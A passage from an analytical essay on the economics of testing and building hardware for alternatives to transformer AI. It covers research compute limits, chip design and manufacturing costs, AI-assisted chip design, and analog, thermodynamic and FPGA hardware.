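Testing at larger scales takes far more compute. Each of Liu and colleagues' small networks took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Training one model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens took as many operations as about 58 of those runs, or most of the 80-round search. A training run as large as Llama 3 8B's would take as many as more than 50,000 of them.

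These tests use the same chips that train the next commercial model and serve customers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. At that ratio, a developer's research computing budget for a year would pay for only three tests at a tenth of the scale of its training. If the tested method ran 14 times slower than a dense network, one test with the same number of operations would cost more than four years of that budget.

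Developers can reduce this cost by testing in stages and stopping early if a method falls behind. But a method that improves faster with scale may look worse at first, as MatMul-free models do, and developers who follow a strict rule for stopping early would reject it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also point out that research is more likely to happen if it fits a company's idle chips. Managers have good reasons to choose a safe improvement to a transformer over a slow test of something unfamiliar, even if an AI system designed both.

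### Whether scarce compute limits AI-driven research

Researchers disagree about how much this would slow research done by large numbers of AI systems. The debate began over a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and Wu cite a forum post by Davidson as a summary of the debate.

Some people expect compute to limit the search for new architectures only weakly, because they think research labour can replace much of it. They argue that more researchers, human or artificial, can choose ideas more carefully, design better experiments and learn more from small ones. Others expect a strong limit because ideas eventually need large tests, so a million researchers would achieve little more than a thousand if they had to share the same chips.

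Economists express this disagreement as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, firms that keep their costs as low as possible use σ per cent more compute per worker. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer holds research back. Whitfill and Wu combine them with a standard formula:

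F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ sets the weight of compute. The table shows how much F grows if labour increases while compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

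With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion is then possible only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from wages, staff numbers and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a firm could afford, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The answers differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while leading models grew so fast that each experiment near their size became more expensive.

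Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute for most firms and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

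Evidence from automated searches is mixed on whether compute is the main limit on discovering algorithms. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) predicts that available compute, rather than researchers' time, will be the limit. ASI-ARCH's count of successful designs also rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which is consistent with that prediction. But *AutoResearch-RL* reports that stopping unpromising runs early made its search up to 2.4 times more efficient, and Liu and colleagues found better designs in the same number of rounds by choosing more carefully which agent went next. In both cases, better judgement replaced some compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that compute can be a bottleneck for training the final model as well as for experiments.

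Automated search will probably help a new paradigm less than it helps improve transformers. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is a reliable guide, a firm can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full run. Developers have trained transformers at many sizes and know fairly well which small results hold up at larger scales. For an unfamiliar method, they would first have to do some large runs to learn which small ones to trust, and AI researchers could not replace those runs with more reasoning.

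## Designing and building different chips

Even if AI makes kernels and compilers easy to write, methods poorly suited to existing chips will still run less efficiently on them. If nobody can rewrite a method to suit those chips, it needs a different chip. AI can help design that chip, because most design work happens on computers. It can help much less with manufacturing, which depends on factories, memory chips and electricity that other customers have often already reserved.

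### From specification to data centre

Hooker quoted $30 million to $80 million and two to three years for a next-generation chip, but those figures date from 2019. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. They work for Verkor, a startup that builds AI systems for chip design, so they have a reason to stress the expense.

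A new chip goes through roughly these stages:

1. Architects write a specification of what the chip computes, how much memory it has and how its parts connect.
2. Engineers describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog.
3. Other engineers verify this description, mostly by simulating it and comparing the results with a trusted model.
4. Design software turns the description into logic gates, finds a place for each one and routes the wires between them.
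5. At tape-out, the company sends the layout to a factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip.
6. The factory processes the wafers, the discs of silicon that carry the chips. This takes about three to four months for an advanced chip.
7. A packaging plant joins the chip to its memory, and engineers test the result.
8. The factory starts volume production, and the buyer installs the chips in a data centre with power, cooling and network links.

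The consultancy IBS estimates that a large chip on a 2-nanometre process, the most advanced kind, costs $725 million to design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, about $314 million of that pays for software and $154 million for verification. If AI made the software free, $411 million of the cost would remain, or $257 million if it made verification free too.

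These estimates are probably too high for most chips. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes IBS's figures as maximums. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* casts doubt on IBS's 2018 estimate of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, since only two or three such chips would exist at that price. IBS later estimated $416 million for the same process.

Designers of an unproven chip can also cut costs by using an older process. ETNews gives a design cost of about $40 million at 28 nanometres. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a mask set for that process at just over $1 million, compared with more than $10 million at 7 nanometres. A mask set at 2 nanometres costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna and colleagues' *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026). An older process makes the chip slower and less efficient, but it lets a small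 company test the idea.

### Why the first version usually fails

In 2024, 14.4 per cent of chip projects had a first version good enough for production. By 2026 the share had fallen to 5 per cent, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by Siemens EDA, one of the three main suppliers of design software. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the share was historically about 30 per cent, but in 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits participants, which makes the older figure hard to compare.

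Verification already takes about half of project time, and Siemens EDA finds that most projects run late. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when their parts interact under real conditions, even though every block is correct and the software runs in emulation. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline up to 2024 in chips working the first time they are manufactured was especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the largest cloud companies. A startup with an unfamiliar kind of chip is in a similar position and should probably plan on manufacturing it at least twice.

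### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip automates part of the layout stage: placing large blocks such as memories. It places one block at a time, then receives a score that is worse if wires are long or areas are crowded. Reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the program and improve later layouts. Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that the program took less than six hours to match or beat layouts that had taken experts months.

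In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method and got much weaker results. A commercial tool often did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had skipped training the program on earlier layouts and had given it far less computing power. Outsiders could not settle the matter by repeating Google's main comparison, because it used confidential TPU designs.

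Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than the best alternative. Placement is also a small part of the schedule. Saving six weeks on a two-year project would shorten it by about 6 per cent. Investors are backing attempts to automate much more of the process. AlphaChip's developers founded the company Ricursive, which was worth $4 billion after an early funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

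### Chips designed by language models

Few chips designed by language models have been manufactured. In 2023 the Chip-Chat project used ChatGPT-4 to write all the Verilog for a small 8-bit processor. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) calls this the first manufactured design whose hardware code came entirely from AI. The processor worked, but an experienced designer had guided the model.

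*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven chip designs from a student programme have gone to a factory that uses an old 130-nanometre process. Students produced two of them, and mentors and professional engineers finalised the other nine. Mirfasihi and colleagues say that the language models did not design correct chips on their own. Of the 108 student teams that entered in 2026, 22 completed all the design phases.

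More ambitious designs exist only as layouts or on reconfigurable FPGAs. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, produced the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured the processor and that the agent used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. Version 2.0 of the agent spent 80 hours on an accelerator that compresses the KV cache and computes attention. It fitted the design to an FPGA but simulated it with a full language model only on texts of 64 tokens.

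In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system had designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs on an FPGA. The company says it outperforms Nvidia's Jetson and calls the design "production-worthy", but has not produced it. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes an earlier project in which agents, with engineers' help, designed two simple processors, one of which was run on an FPGA.

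The most detailed record is in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which logs 232 tasks that Claude Code attempted over six months while building an encryption accelerator on an FPGA. Claude Code succeeded at 72 per cent of them. Its success rate was 77 to 85 per cent for documentation, research and similar work, but 50 to 53 per cent for fitting the design to the chip and getting the hardware to run. Park and colleagues think it failed most often when the evidence it needed was in the hardware and not in any file it could read.

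The accelerator passed all the standard tests despite a fault, because none of their fixed inputs triggered it. The accelerator makes digital signatures by generating candidates until one passes a check on every number in it. The memory delivered the last one or two numbers of each group of 256 after the circuit had decided, so the accelerator could accept a bad candidate. Randomised tests exposed the fault, and the corrected design then produced 301,343 signatures without an error. The team only had to load the new version onto the FPGA, whereas correcting the same fault in a manufactured chip would have required new masks and months of waiting.

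*QiMeng* (2025) argues that the need for guaranteed correctness conflicts with the probabilistic output of language models. Park and colleagues' experience suggests that an unreliable designer can still produce a correct chip if the tests are good enough. For an unusual chip, someone first has to write the trusted model that the tests rely on.

### How much time AI has saved

AI has probably reduced the time it takes to write hardware code, write tests and lay out chips, but there are few reliable measurements. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* finds that all the claimed speed-ups come from vendors or their customers, who measure different things against different baselines. Engineers still decide the architecture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

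Huxiu reports that AI is cutting chip design time from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with Broadcom and taped out in about nine months. Broadcom has designed chips for decades and has many tested circuits to reuse, so it is unclear how much of the time saved is due to AI. Huxiu considers such circuits and companies' private design records the main barrier for newcomers.

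Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. But their agent sometimes read Verilog as a list of steps, although the circuits Verilog describes all work at the same time, and it once tried to speed up a chip by reducing the number of dependent lines of code. They conclude that experienced architects will have to keep guiding such systems. There may be no architects with that experience for a paradigm that has never had a chip.

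### When a special chip repays its cost

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) analyses when a specialised processor is worth developing. In this analysis, the decision depends on the chip's fixed cost, its speed advantage, the number of chips customers will buy, and how fast general-purpose processors improve in the meantime. Rapid improvement in general-purpose processors makes a specialised chip less worthwhile, as happened with Lisp machines. As CPUs improved more slowly, specialisation became worthwhile in smaller markets. For a new AI paradigm, a specialised chip now has to be compared with GPUs instead of CPUs.

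Suppose an alternative method needs a tenth as many operations as a dense network, but each operation costs twice as much on a chip made for it as on today's GPUs. In the break-even test, *a* is 10 and *p* is 2, so the work costs a fifth as much as it does now. Suppose also that the chip takes two years and $400 million to develop, and that GPUs do 40 per cent more work per dollar each year.

| Years after the decision | Cost on the new chip, compared with the latest GPU | Saving |
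|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 4 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 108% | none |

Over its useful life, the chip saves 129 per cent of one year's spending on GPUs. It repays its cost if customers would otherwise spend at least $310 million a year on GPUs for this work. If AI cut development time to one year, the chip would be in use for another year and the threshold would fall to about $200 million. If AI also halved the development cost, the threshold would be about $100 million.

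Developers that spend billions on computing are well above all these thresholds, so cost alone would not stop them if they trusted the figure of 10 for *a*. If they thought the method had only a one-in-five chance of working, the original threshold would rise fivefold, to about $1.55 billion. Cheaper design reduces the amount at risk, and small experiments can improve the odds.

### Factories, memory and power

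AI can't remove the queue for manufacturing. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports IBS's estimate of $28 billion for one new factory and a price of $30,000 per wafer. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size, so each costs about $500 before accounting for testing and faulty chips. The fixed cost is much larger, at $40,000 per chip if a company makes 10,000. The bigger difficulty for a small customer is getting wafers at all, because a new factory takes years to build and large customers reserve capacity in advance.

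The same applies to advanced packaging, which joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would account for about 60 per cent of the demand for TSMC's advanced packaging in 2026. HBM is also scarce. Patel and Singh report that the International Energy Agency expects the shortage, which began in 2025, to last until at least the end of 2027. A chip that keeps its data in on-chip memory would avoid this shortage, but it could hold only a small model.

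Electricity is also limited. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption. A power shortage would make more efficient chips more attractive, because a company with a fixed supply could do more computing with them.

Most of the money goes to machines for dense matrix multiplication. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) reported in March that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and the companies have since raised their plans. GPUs account for roughly 80 per cent of accelerator revenue, according to Patel and Singh. Suppliers of memory, packaging and power equipment therefore plan their factories around these chips.

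### Betting on the transformer

Some startups are making chips more specialised than GPUs. In 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Etched could devote more of the chip to matrix multiplication because it removed the circuits that other programs need. It claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B, but published no independent test of that figure with the announcement.

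Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds a single model's weights permanently into the circuits that use them, so its chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory and needs no HBM. In February 2026 the company opened a public demonstration of its first chip, which runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas acknowledged that rounding the weights aggressively made the answers somewhat worse.

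Such a chip is useful only while customers still want that model. Taalas keeps most of the design fixed and changes only two of the chip's layers for a new model, which it says takes about two months. This makes it cheap to change the weights, but a different kind of network would need a new design. If chips like these succeed, they will lower the cost of transformers and so raise the *a* that any rival needs. Tselepi and colleagues found that in image generation, too, new hardware came only after a type of model had become established.

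### Analog and thermodynamic chips

Analog chips calculate with physical quantities such as voltages. In one common design, each weight is the conductance of a small component, which determines how much current flows at a given voltage. Applying 2 and 3 volts to components with conductances of 4 and 5 units produces currents of 8 and 15, which add up to 23 where the wires meet. A grid of such components multiplies a vector by a matrix without moving the weights.

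The results then have to be converted back into digital numbers. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, write that this conversion, along with calibration and imperfect components, can cancel the energy saving. The grid also does not help with softmax or the KV cache. If matrix products used 80 per cent of a chip's energy and the grid reduced that to zero, the chip would still use a fifth as much energy as before, plus whatever the converters used. Bell Laboratories had the same problem in the 1980s. And since these grids multiply matrices, they would do little for a paradigm based on other operations.

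Thermodynamic chips are a larger departure because they use random electrical noise, which other designers try to suppress. Extropic builds circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1. If a circuit's inputs add up to *h*, its output should be 1 with probability

1/(1 + e⁻ʰ)

which is 73 per cent when *h* is 1. A GPU has to compute an exponential, generate a random number and compare the two. Extropic's circuit produces the random bit directly, which would help probabilistic models that need billions of such samples. In October 2025 the company showed a small prototype chip. Its estimate of 10,000 times less energy than a GPU comes from simulating a larger chip on a simple task, generating small pictures of clothes.

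Normal Computing uses noise to do linear algebra. A weight on a spring jiggles slightly because of heat, and making the spring four times as stiff cuts the variance of its position to a quarter. In a network of electrical circuits that behave like springs, the variances and covariances give the inverse of the matrix of stiffnesses. The company's researchers inverted 8-by-8 matrices this way on a circuit board, and in August 2025 the company announced the tape-out of its first chip. The method is imprecise, though, and measuring a variance to within about 1 per cent takes 20,000 independent samples.

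Unconventional AI, founded by Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build analog computers that use much less energy, but it had not yet shown a working chip. None of the three companies has published a result that competes with a leading model, so their work so far provides some evidence about the circuits themselves but very little about whether those circuits can support capable AI.

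### Reconfigurable chips

An FPGA lets researchers test a new circuit without paying for masks. It contains many small programmable logic blocks connected by a network of switches, and the owner can change the design within minutes. Researchers can build dedicated circuits for patterns that GPUs handle badly, such as branching or scattered bits.

This flexibility makes circuits larger and slower. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found in 2007 that a circuit made from programmable logic took up about 35 times the area of a custom one and ran 3.4 to 4.6 times slower, so it did at least 119 times less work per unit of area. FPGAs that include ready-made multipliers do better. In a more recent example, an encryption circuit by Krishna and colleagues runs at 1 gigahertz on an FPGA and at 3.2 gigahertz in a simulated 7-nanometre design. Their attention accelerator fills much of three of the four dies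 in a large FPGA, but would need only an estimated 5.7 square millimetres of a custom 16-nanometre chip.

Memory also limits FPGAs. Xu and colleagues note that an FPGA's efficiency depends heavily on its memory bandwidth and on how well the design fits the available blocks, and that transformers make the bandwidth problem worse. An FPGA is therefore a poor substitute for a GPU in training a large model. It is more useful for showing that an unusual circuit works, and for measuring how many cycles and bytes it needs, before anyone pays for a custom chip. The agents that wrote the designs above make FPGA programming much easier than it was when Hooker called it painful and slow.

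### Entering with the next replacement

The money already spent on installed GPUs is a weaker barrier to switching than its size suggests. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years and buy new ones all the time, so they can adopt another chip in their next order without scrapping working GPUs. Replacing the installed GPUs this way would still take a long time.

The table gives a rough estimate of that delay for a chip on an advanced process, assuming that researchers have already proved the method at scale, that the chip needs two rounds of manufacturing, and that the buyer can get wafers, packaging, memory and power. The design time with AI is Jalapeño's, and the other times are assumptions.

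| Step | Without AI (months) | With AI (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 24 | 9 |
| First manufacture, packaging and tests | 6 | 6 |
| Repairs and second manufacture | 8 | 6 |
| Volume production and first installation | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 33 |

The chip then has to spread through the fleet. If companies replace a fifth of their chips each year and buy only the new kind, it makes up half of the fleet after two and a half years. If the fleet is also growing by 50 per cent a year, purchases in the first year equal 70 per cent of the old fleet, and the new chip reaches half in just over a year. In total, the new chip would take about four to five years to make up half of the fleet with AI, or five to seven without it.

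Buyers would probably switch more gradually than this, because they have long-term contracts and would want to see the chip run reliably first. The shortage of HBM could also delay a chip that needs it. But a company short of power might replace old GPUs early if the new chip did much more work per watt. Using AI to design chips could shorten the wait further, but even if it reduced the design time to nothing, 24 of the 33 months would remain.
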